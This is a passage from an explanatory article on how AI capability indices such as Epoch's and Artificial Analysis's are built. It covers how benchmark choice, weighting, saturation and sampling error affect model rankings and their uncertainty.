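| Fixed points | WinoGrande: difficulty 0, slope 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 |
| Uncertainty | How far a value can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |
| Minimum for a model | Four scores | Four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 |

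The last row excludes models that have only taken tests far too easy or far too hard for them. Neither of GPT-4o mini's scores in the earlier example, 91% and 7%, would count towards the four it needs. A model that qualifies through other tests keeps all its scores, including those near 0 and 1.

### Intervals and anchors

The two anchor models have no credible interval because Epoch fixes their values by definition. Their capabilities are as uncertain as those of other models, but this uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals, which describe their positions relative to the anchors. Models close to an anchor in capability therefore tend to have narrow intervals. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, which came from the older method, GPT-5.1 had an interval of 148.6 to 150.8, while Claude Fable 5, further up the scale, had an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Cerebras-GPT-13B, a weak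 model from 2023, had an interval 23 points wide.

The order of two models may be fairly certain even when their intervals overlap. If the true distance between the anchors differs from Epoch's estimate, all the models above GPT-5 move in the same direction. This uncertainty widens their intervals without changing their order. A direct estimate of the gap between two models would be more useful for ranking them than two separate intervals.

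Values also shift when Epoch recalculates the index, sometimes by more than the slight amounts that Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, had a value of 134.9 in the early version of the index and 140.6 in September 2026. GPT-4.1 moved by only about one point over the same period. Kimi K2 may have gained new benchmark scores in the meantime, but the model was the same, so a comparison of two models should use values from the same day.

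### What one index point means

Each additional index point raises a model's log-odds on a benchmark by that benchmark's slope, which multiplies its odds by a fixed factor, 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. The gain in percentage points depends on the model's starting score. On ARC-AGI, ten index points take a model from 50% to 89%, but the next ten take it only to 98.5%.

Epoch writes in its FAQ that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, for instance, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete.

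*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the equal spacing comes from the formula, not the data. Epoch assumes an S-shaped curve by convention, and a different curve would space the models differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives good evidence for this objection. The researchers repeated their analysis with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did. With the straight line, going from 50% to 60% takes as much capability as going from 85% to 95%. With the S-curve, the second gain takes three times as much as the first (on ARC-AGI, 5.8 index points compared with 1.9). If both curves fit equally well, the scores can't show which spacing is correct.

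The essay also questions the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the scores would show only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that kept that order would be just as valid. If AI progress slowed while researchers built new tests that each covered a narrower range of ability, scores on every new test would still climb quickly. Epoch's method can attribute the climb to steeper slopes instead of faster progress, but only because it assumes the curves have the same shape.

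These objections matter more for small gaps than for large ones. According to the essay, another curve would leave the broad picture much the same, and index values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. No reasonable curve would put Llama 2-70B near GPT-5. But whether one company's two-point improvement at 160 is as large as another's at 145 depends heavily on the curve.

### Whether one ability is enough

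The formula allows a model only one capability, which Epoch calls an over-simplification. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that it still accounted for 81% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The remaining errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

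*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found that estimating four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than estimating one. Part of that improvement probably came from including groups of people in the data, since some puzzles that are hard for AI models are easy for people.

Because the method estimates only one capability value per model, it fits specialised models poorly. For a hypothetical model that scores 90% on ARC-AGI and 30% on WeirdML, the first score alone implies a capability of about 156 and the second about 135. A least-squares fit to both gives about 151, where the expected scores are 76% and 61%, so the index value describes neither result well. Epoch warns in its FAQ that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field.

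Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model from Alibaba, may be a real example. In the 2025 data it scored 84% on GSM8K, slightly above Gemini 1.5 Flash's 82%, but its index value was 113.6 and Gemini's was 122.0. Qwen's scores on other tests must have lowered its estimate.

Epoch also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software engineering, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only the scores in that field. For cybersecurity, it added 34 benchmarks because the general index included almost none on the subject. A model that is very good at finding security holes would therefore get little credit for it in the general index. The separate values can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because Epoch scales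 them all to rise at the general index's pace.

The method also gives too much weight to groups of similar benchmarks, because it treats a model's deviation from its expected score on one test as unrelated to its deviations on others. A model that is unusually good at mathematics will probably score higher than expected on every mathematics test, but the method counts each result as separate evidence of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would in effect double its weight without adding any questions. The credible intervals would also be too narrow.

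### Whether missing scores do any harm

The method ignores missing scores. This is safe if, given a model's other scores, the reason a score is missing is unrelated to how the model would have done. That is probably true of a 2026 model with no GSM8K score, because everyone expects it to score close to 100% and the result would add very little. But the assumption is untested for some older skills. The four-axis analysis found eight question-answering benchmarks that nobody had run on any model released after mid-2024. If newer models had become worse at those tests, the index wouldn't show it.

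Selective reporting is more harmful. Suppose a developer runs eight benchmarks, each of which would typically place a model within five points of the model's true capability, and publishes only the four most flattering results. If the errors follow a bell curve, those four would place the model about 3.6 points too high on average. The method cannot distinguish scores withheld because they were low from scores missing because an evaluator lacked time. Credible intervals don't help, since they reflect only the published scores.

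If all developers were equally selective, much of the error would cancel out. Every model would appear to do well, so the benchmarks would look easier and the estimated capabilities would come back down. The ranking becomes less accurate when some developers are more selective than others, or when a developer's scores are on the same benchmark as complete results from independent evaluators.

Epoch accepts that relying on developers' reports alone could bias the index, but says in its FAQ that it also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. This is a reasonable safeguard for a model that many outsiders have tested, but a weaker one for a new model with only a few scores, particularly if most of them come from its developer.

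*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to measure the problem by splitting 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later into those on which a major developer had published at least one score and those on which none had. Models appeared more capable on the first group by 0.12 of the paper's units, or about three index points. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

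This is weak reassurance. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a bias of a few points, enough to reorder the leading models. The test also can't distinguish selective reporting from training to the benchmark, and averaging would largely hide a bias that affected only one company. A more direct test would compare a developer's published scores with independent runs of the same model on all the benchmarks it could have reported.

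### Whether results from different harnesses are comparable

Epoch uses a consistent set-up for the benchmarks it runs itself, but many scores come from outside evaluators, who often test different models with different harnesses. The formula has no term for the harness. If a better harness raises a model's score on WeirdML from 50% to 60%, that result alone suggests a gain of five index points, while the same improvement on ARC-AGI suggests a gain of two. The final value changes less because it also depends on the model's other scores, but the change still looks like a difference between the underlying models.

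For the paper, the researchers left out results from agents that developers had tuned for one benchmark, such as the many harnesses built for SWE-bench Verified. When a model had several scores on a benchmark under different settings, they kept the highest. The four-axis analysis reports that the index also takes a model's best score on each benchmark. This rule makes sense for estimating what a model can do at full effort, but it favours models that evaluators have tested many times, because each attempt is another chance of a high score. It can also combine results from different effort settings, so the index value may describe a model under a combination of settings that no customer uses.

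Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimates can vary with how evaluators test a model, and proposes building shared evaluation software to make scores comparable. Artificial Analysis already avoids much of this problem by running every model through the same software, but limited time and money restrict which models and tests it can run.

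## How the choice of benchmarks and weights changes the ranking

Suppose that three models take two tests, and an index averages the results.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Equal weights | 60/40 | 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 62 | 66 | 66.8 | 65.2 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 65 | 62 | 68 |

B ranks first with equal weights, A ranks first if Test 1 gets 60% of the weight, and C ranks first if Test 2 does. B leads only when Test 1 gets between about 47% and 52% of the weight, and it isn't the best model on either test. A or C would be a better choice for someone who needs only one of the two skills.

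Averages tend to favour models that do fairly well everywhere. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) examined this on TabArena, a leaderboard of machine-learning models for data in tables. A model could come first on more than half the datasets and still miss the top ten under four of the leaderboard's five main ways of combining results. The exception was the harmonic mean of a model's ranks, which depends mostly on its best results. A model that comes 1st on one dataset and 50th on another has a harmonic mean rank of about 2, but an ordinary mean rank of 25.5. The harmonic mean is more useful to someone who can pick a different model for each job, and the ordinary mean to someone who must use one model for everything.

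### Measuring redundancy between benchmarks

The weights matter less when the tests rank the models more similarly. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) measured how much real benchmarks agree by calculating their effective dimensionality.

The calculation starts with a grid that has a row for each test and a column for each model. Subtracting each row's average leaves only the differences between models. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the grid into independent patterns and gives each one a singular value, σ, whose square measures how much of the variation the pattern accounts for. The formula is

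effective dimensionality = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

where Σ means the sum over all the patterns. One pattern that accounts for everything gives a value of 1, and six equally large patterns give 6. Two patterns that account for 90% and 10% of the variation give only about 1.2, because a weak second pattern adds little.

Sha and Zhao applied the formula to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. The data cover 4,576 models, mostly older open-weight ones. The six scores had an effective dimensionality of 1.7, so they behaved like fewer than two independent measurements. The largest pattern accounted for 75.6% of the variation in the scores.

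BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, overlapped most clearly. Their rank correlation was 0.96, where 1 means that two tests order the models identically and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. It was at least 0.88 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao examined separately. An average of the six scores therefore counts nearly the same information twice. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, a test of following instructions, changed it by 0.30.

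The names of a benchmark's categories are a poor guide to its breadth. MMLU-Pro covers 14 subjects, but its subject scores have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1, and its mathematics and physics results have a correlation of 0.99. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 29. Topics add little to its variety, since the effective dimensionality was about 18 for 100 tasks that all use the same software library and about 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries. Sha and Zhao think differences in the tasks' logic matter more.

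The value of 29 overstates the number of separate abilities. Pass-or-fail results inflate the measure, and only about eight of BigCodeBench's patterns were larger than chance would produce. When Sha and Zhao split the models at random, only one or two patterns reliably appeared in both halves. The value also depends on the number of models, falling from 29 with 153 models to 7 with ten. Effective dimensionality is therefore better for finding redundant tests than for counting abilities.

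### Changing the leaderboard's weights

Sha and Zhao also recalculated the Open LLM ranking with 10,000 random sets of weights. In 38% of them, the model that led with equal weights lost first place, and 23 different models came first at least once. These weights varied widely, so the researchers repeated the test with smaller and larger variations.

| Typical distance of a weight from 16.7% | How often the leader changed |
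|---|---|
| About 5 percentage points | 12% |
| About 7 percentage points | 19% |
| About 14 percentage points | 38% |
| About 29 percentage points | 63% |

The model that ranked first when the benchmarks had equal weights was 441st on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. That is still in the top tenth of the table, but someone who only needed mathematics would have had 440 better choices.

Removing benchmarks also had large effects. Without MMLU-Pro, only about 3% of all pairs of models swapped order, yet the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Keeping only IFEval, MATH and MuSR (a set of reasoning problems in story form) swapped about 8% of pairs, and only five of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. Sha and Zhao also tried every combination of four benchmarks. The combination that best matched the full ranking swapped about 3% of pairs, and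 the worst match swapped about 12%. The best match included both BBH and MMLU-Pro, probably because the full ranking also counts twice what those two benchmarks share.

Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. This is plausible but hard to confirm from their results, because they mostly measured the effect of weights by whether the top model changed, and the effect of selection by how many pairs of models swapped order. Leaving out a benchmark is also the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the two choices differ in degree. Changing the weight of coding from 20% to 25% may affect the ranking less than leaving coding out.

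### A limit on what one average can preserve

If two tests disagree, no average can agree closely with both. Let x and y be the models' scores on two tests, standardised so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. For the average c = (x + y)/2,

covariance of c and x = (1 + r)/2

variance of c = (1 + 1 + 2r)/4 = (1 + r)/2

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of c gives the correlation:

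correlation of c and x = √((1 + r)/2)

The correlation between c and y is the same. Giving x more weight raises the average's correlation with x and lowers its correlation with y, so this value is the highest correlation a weighted average can have with both tests at once. For BBH and MMLU-Pro, the limit is 0.99, so the average can correlate almost perfectly with both. For two unrelated tests, it is 0.71. For A, B and C in the opening example, r is −0.998 and the limit is 0.03.

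In a group of 188 models with detailed public results, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR, so no average of the two can have a correlation above √0.18, or about 0.42, with both. An average that gave MATH twice the weight of MuSR would have a correlation of 0.87 with MATH but −0.18 with MuSR, so models with higher averages would tend to do slightly worse on MuSR.

This figure applies only to the 188 models. Across all 4,576, the correlation between the two tests is about +0.5 and the limit is 0.87. Much of the difference comes from model size. The full leaderboard has a different mix of small and large models, and larger models tend to do better on both tests. (The −0.64 is also a rank correlation, so the limit of 0.42 strictly applies to an average of the models' ranks, not their scores.)

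### Checks on newer models

The Open LLM Leaderboard may exaggerate how easily the top-ranked model changes, because many of its models are modified versions of one another with similar scores. Several benchmarks from 2026 tested fewer, newer models under different weights, and in most of them the top ranks were more stable.

*Dual Exam* (2026) ranks ten AI agents on 1,088 tasks and counts every task equally. Because 524 tasks involve physical settings and only 109 involve science, physical tasks make up 48% of the index and science 10%. When the researchers gave each of the four domains 25%, GPT-6 Astra stayed first, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth to second. DeepSeek gained because it averaged 44 on science tasks and about 15 on physical ones. Astra stayed first because it had led by more than ten points, whereas only 2.4 points had separated second place from sixth.

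*SQBench* (Sun, 2026) compared 27 model configurations on 220 office and business tasks under five sets of weights, and Kimi K3 came first every time. The alternative rankings had correlations of 0.936 to 0.984 with the main one and shared eight or nine of its top ten, though models in the middle changed places. Kimi K3 did better than second-placed Claude Opus 4.8 on two of the three groups of tasks and only two percentage points worse on the third, which tests basic skills. If the other two groups were weighted equally, Claude would overtake Kimi K3 only if basic skills received more than about 63% of the total weight, which is far more than they receive in any of the five schemes.

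Three other checks also found a stable top group:

- *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, compared seven models under three sets of weights. The top four and the last place stayed the same, and only models with similar scores in the middle swapped.
- *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the average of nine measures. Leaving out any one measure swapped at most one of the 78 pairs of models.
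- *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests whether models adapt their manner of writing to the prompt, found the same top four under every set of weights. The order within the top three depended on the weights.

Rankings were much less stable in *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and ranked them with weights that favoured general skills, professional knowledge or reasoning. The average model's best and worst ranks were 11.4 places apart, compared with 3.8 to 6.1 on two older Chinese benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 1st to 12th. ReLE normally tests each model on only a sample of its questions to save money, but the average shift was still 10.8 places when 50 models were tested on the full set, so sampling error explains little of the movement.

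A shift of 11.4 places is less than 4% of a table with 304 models, so the ranking as a whole is less unstable than it may seem. The fall from 1st to 12th matters more to a buyer. One weakness of the study is that the percentages it gives for its general-skills weighting don't add up to 100%.

In all these studies, the benchmark's own creators chose which alternative weights to try. Fang and colleagues present changes in the ranking as evidence that their tests separate different skills, while several of the others argue that their rankings are sound because they stay stable. If a benchmark publishes its component scores, readers can calculate which weights would change the leader and don't have to rely on either interpretation.

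### Why diverse tests make rankings less stable

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system based on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks that combine ranks. With at least three models and three tasks, no such benchmark can always:

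- produce a consistent order, whatever the rankings on the individual tasks;
- prevent a single task from deciding the whole order;
- put one model above another if every task does; and
- decide the order of two models only from how the tasks rank those two.

Benchmarks that rank models by how often each beats the others violate the last condition. As an example, Zhang and Hardt compare models X, Y and Z on nine tasks, then add a fourth model, W.

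| Number of tasks | Order before W joins | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first, X and Y are tied with ten wins each. Adding W doesn't change the order of X, Y and Z on any task, but Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats W on only six, so Y moves ahead of X.

Deciding each pair by majority would avoid this problem but create a cycle. X beats Y on six of the nine tasks, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five, so no ranking can agree with all three results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cycles in HELM, a public set of language-model evaluations that records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. They found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When they ranked models by average position instead, adding one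 model changed the order of others in 44 subjects. For example, Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already in a history ranking, but adding it moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus because Llama 2's speed fell between theirs.

Accuracy, speed and brevity probably conflict more than tests of ability do, so cycles may be rarer in a capability index. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that majority decisions can't produce cycles if the rankings have enough structure. One sufficient condition is that the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the models on either side lower the further they are from it. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

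Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, such as the Artificial Analysis index, where adding a new model doesn't change the other models' totals. But an average counts ten points on one test the same as ten points on another, even if points are much easier to gain on one of the tests.

To test how much the weights affect the ranking, Zhang and Hardt randomised part of a task's answer key. This moves every model's score towards chance by the same proportion, which keeps the models in the same order on that task but effectively reduces the task's weight in the average. A program then searched for the combination of reductions that would change the overall ranking the most.

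Across seven benchmarks that average scores, this worst-case change had a correlation of 0.96 with diversity, which measures how differently a benchmark's tasks rank models. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst case reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. An earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst case reversed 54%. For benchmarks that combine ranks, the researchers added models instead of randomising answers and found a weaker correlation of 0.61.

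These results were observed on particular benchmarks and have not been proven to hold in general. They also describe deliberately damaging changes that can remove almost all of a task's influence. When at least half of each answer key had to stay intact, the worst case for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% of pairs to 13%. Still, an index that covers many different skills will usually have a less stable ranking than one that measures a single skill several times.

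### Whether benchmarks measure one general ability

A ranking can be stable even when the benchmarks cover diverse subjects, if one general ability determines how well models do in all of them. One piece of evidence for such an ability is that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks. In that study, tests of economic tasks correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with one another.

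Factor analysis explains many correlations through a few hidden quantities, called factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a similar method and attributed 90% of the variation on five benchmarks to one dimension, though with only 19 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies with more mixed results. One, of 29 models, found three factors, and the other found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

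Scores on different benchmarks may be correlated because newer models tend to be better at everything. The capability scale built in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) had a correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch index across 504 models, but it also had a correlation of 0.88 with release date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tested this explanation by removing the average improvement over time, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. Release date is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but differences in size and training budget between models of the same age could also produce these correlations.

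Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation, and its weights were all positive. The next component, "Claudiness", combined good results on agent tasks with poor results on visual tests and very difficult mathematics. The five models with the most Claudiness all came from Anthropic, and the five with the least all came from OpenAI.

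This second component was only borderline significant. The analysis also filled in missing scores from similar models, which could have made the data look simpler than they are. But the component matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents, so it is probably more than noise.

Epoch's article offers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The article treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's progress with agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

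The disagreement affects how well an index score predicts skills it doesn't test. In a deep world, a high score would be good evidence of ability at a new kind of task, but in a contingent world that ability would depend on whether developers had trained for that kind of task. Epoch's article suggests trying models on an unusual test they can't have seen, but outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to say what would be unusual.

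The four-axis version of the Epoch index makes more accurate predictions, which is stronger evidence against a single ability. Its axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The number and meaning of these axes are less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had scores, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, for example that each new model in a family will probably improve on the last.

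Other possible rivals to a general factor have turned up in narrower studies:

- After removing the main dimension, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found separate groups of reasoning and execution tests, with correlations as low as −0.80 between them. Some of this is arithmetic. Once the shared part is gone, a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others.
- *AGC-Bench* (2026) found a creativity factor across 83 models that remained after its researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. However, fluid reasoning is only one part of general capability.
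- *The Price of Intelligence* compared its general scale with ability estimates from individual questions on five benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10.
- *ReLE* found an average correlation of just 0.26 between its 22 skill areas, far below the figures from other studies. It included models specialised for using tools, which may partly explain the difference.

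Together, these studies suggest that one number can summarise large differences between models fairly well, but they give much less support for using it to rank models of similar overall ability.

### Why agreement weakens among the leaders

Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. A comparison that includes GPT-2 and the latest models will therefore produce high correlations between tests, even if they rank the latest models differently.

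A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a separate strength on that test, and that the two are independent. The correlation between two tests is then

correlation = general variance / (general variance + specific variance)

If general ability has a standard deviation of 2 across all models and specific strengths have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between scores on two tests is 4/5, or 0.80. Among the ten best models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The correlation would then be 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, even though the tests and the spread of specific strengths are the same.

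Selecting models by their total score weakens the correlation further. A model with mediocre mathematics results can reach the top ten only by doing well elsewhere, so within that group, models that are stronger on one test tend to be weaker on another, even if high scores tend to occur together across all models. In the opening example, A, B and C have almost equal totals, so a model that scores higher on one test has to score lower on the other.

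Real data fit this explanation only partly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between a coding test and a science test across 34 models, and that the models from before 2025 covered too narrow a range of coding scores to reveal the link. But there were only five such models, too few to estimate a correlation whatever their range. Sha and Zhao sorted the Open LLM models by average score and calculated the effective dimensionality for 500 at a time. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

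A narrow range of ability can't fully explain that rise, because the models in the upper-middle groups also had similar total scores. Sha and Zhao suggest that the strongest models differed more in their training, with some developers concentrating on reasoning and others on knowledge or instruction following.

A small change in weights can change the order at the top of the Artificial Analysis index. In version 5.0, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by about one point. Opus was four percentage points ahead on FrontierCode and eleven behind on CritPt, so moving ten percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would lower its score by 1.5 points relative to Astra's and put Astra first.

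## Saturation and measurement error at the top of the table

In November 2026, the highest value on the Epoch index rose from 169 to 174. The record has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points is roughly four months of progress. On ARC-AGI, the steeper of the two tests in Epoch's worked example, the same gain would raise a model's expected score by less than half a percentage point.

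### Why scores bunch up near the ceiling

In the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI uses, the expected score p rises with capability at the rate

rate = slope × p × (1 − p)

The term p × (1 − p), where p is the model's score, is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The same small gain in capability therefore raises a score of 99% by only about 1/25 as much as it raises a score of 50%. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so its scores approach 100% after a much smaller gain in capability.

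| Rise in capability | Gain on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | Gain on WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 150 | 24.5 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |
| 169 to 174 | 0.45 percentage points | 3.9 percentage points |

If a test had 100 questions, a gain of 0.45 percentage points would be less than half a question.

Random variation in the scores also shrinks near the ceiling, but more slowly. Dividing Epoch's typical deviation by the rate above gives the margin of error when a single score is used to estimate capability:

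margin in index points = 2 × noise / (slope × √(p × (1 − p)))

With a noise of 0.1 on both tests, the margin of error grows from about two points at a capability of 145 to 19 at 174 on ARC-AGI, and from five to nine on WeirdML. ARC-AGI, the more precise test at 145, is therefore the less precise one at 174. Reducing the margin at 174 to two points would take about 18 independent tests like WeirdML.

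Mistakes in a test's answer key lower the score that a flawless model can reach. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, that model scores about 95%. On a test like ARC-AGI, the formula would convert that score to a capability of about 159, however capable the model was. The best score Epoch lists for SWE-bench Verified is 83%, and faulty tests may account for part of the remaining 17%.

### What saturation does to each kind of index

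Suppose an average weights ARC-AGI and WeirdML equally. A model at 150 would lead one at 145 by 17 points on this average, but a model at 174 would lead one at 169 by only about two. The order of the leading models then depends on the tests where scores can still rise.

Artificial Analysis avoids saturation by replacing saturated tests, as it did for version 4.0, and its current index still has plenty of room for higher scores. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The top score was 58 when version 5.0 launched in October.

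A hidden-ability index corrects for the flattening curves, so a five-point difference should still appear as five points, but it has fewer informative tests for estimating that difference. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* lists the best score so far on six benchmarks. In late November 2026, four were at 94% or higher, including 100% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A perfect score shows that a model is far above a test's difficulty but not how far. The estimates for the leaders therefore depend mostly on the few hard tests that remain, so an unusually good or bad result on one of them has a larger effect.

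The credible intervals in Epoch's data from September 1, 2026, which came from its older method, were wider for more capable models.

| Model | Index value | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 154.6 to 158.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | 5.9 |
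| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

Saturation is probably only part of the reason, because intervals also widen with distance from the anchor at 150. The last four models in the table are within 1.5 points of one another, and each of their intervals is much wider than that.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, roughly level with GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) calls them the top two models on the index. By late November the highest score on Epoch's site was 173, presumably because Epoch had recalculated the index. If the leaders' intervals are as wide as Claude Fable 5's was in September, each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

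Gaps between older models have shifted too. GPT-5.2 was a quarter of a point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in the September data and about two points ahead in late November.

### The sampling error of the Artificial Analysis index

The tests in the Artificial Analysis index are harder to saturate, but several of them are small, so luck affects the scores. A model may happen to suit the particular tasks in a test, or may happen to succeed on a particular attempt. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one a model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a model that passes a share p of n tasks, it is

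standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to five of the nine tests, using the task counts and weights that Artificial Analysis gives for version 5.0.1. It assumes that a model scores 50% on each test and that repeated attempts at a task always give the same result, so repeats add no information.

| Test | Tasks | Standard error of score | Weight | Error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
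| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4 points | 15% | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 points | 10% | 0.62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 6.0 points | 15% | 0.90 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 7.9 points | 10% | 0.79 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 10% | 0.16 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives about 1.5 index points. A 95% margin is about twice that, or three points either way. Adding AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf and AA-Omniscience barely changes the total, because they have low weights or many questions. AA-Briefcase, with 91 tasks and a 15% weight, would add more, but the error in its Elo rating has to be calculated differently.

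Repeated attempts reduce the standard error if their results vary. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, the five tests would have a combined standard error of only 0.8 points, so the true standard error is probably between 0.8 and 1.5. Repeats can't reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks, so an interval based only on rerunning the same tasks would be narrower than three points either way. It would show how reproducible a model's score is on those tasks, but a buyer also wants to know how the model would do on others.

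Halving the error from the choice of tasks requires four times as many tasks, which is expensive for the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, according to O'Shei.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If the errors in two models' totals were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. It is usually smaller because all models are scored on the same tests, and a set of tasks that is unusually hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. The error they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

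Suppose two models attempt the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench. Both pass 25 of them and both fail another 25. Only the first model passes ten of the remaining 16, and only the second passes the other six. The first model therefore leads by four tasks, or six percentage points. Only those 16 tasks help show which model is better, and the standard error of the lead is about √16 / 66, which is also six percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of nearly nine points.

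In this example, the correlation between the two models' results is about 0.5. If the correlation were the same across the index, the difference between two totals would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. It would be better to calculate this error from the real task-by-task results, because the correlation is probably higher for two models from the same company than for two from different companies.

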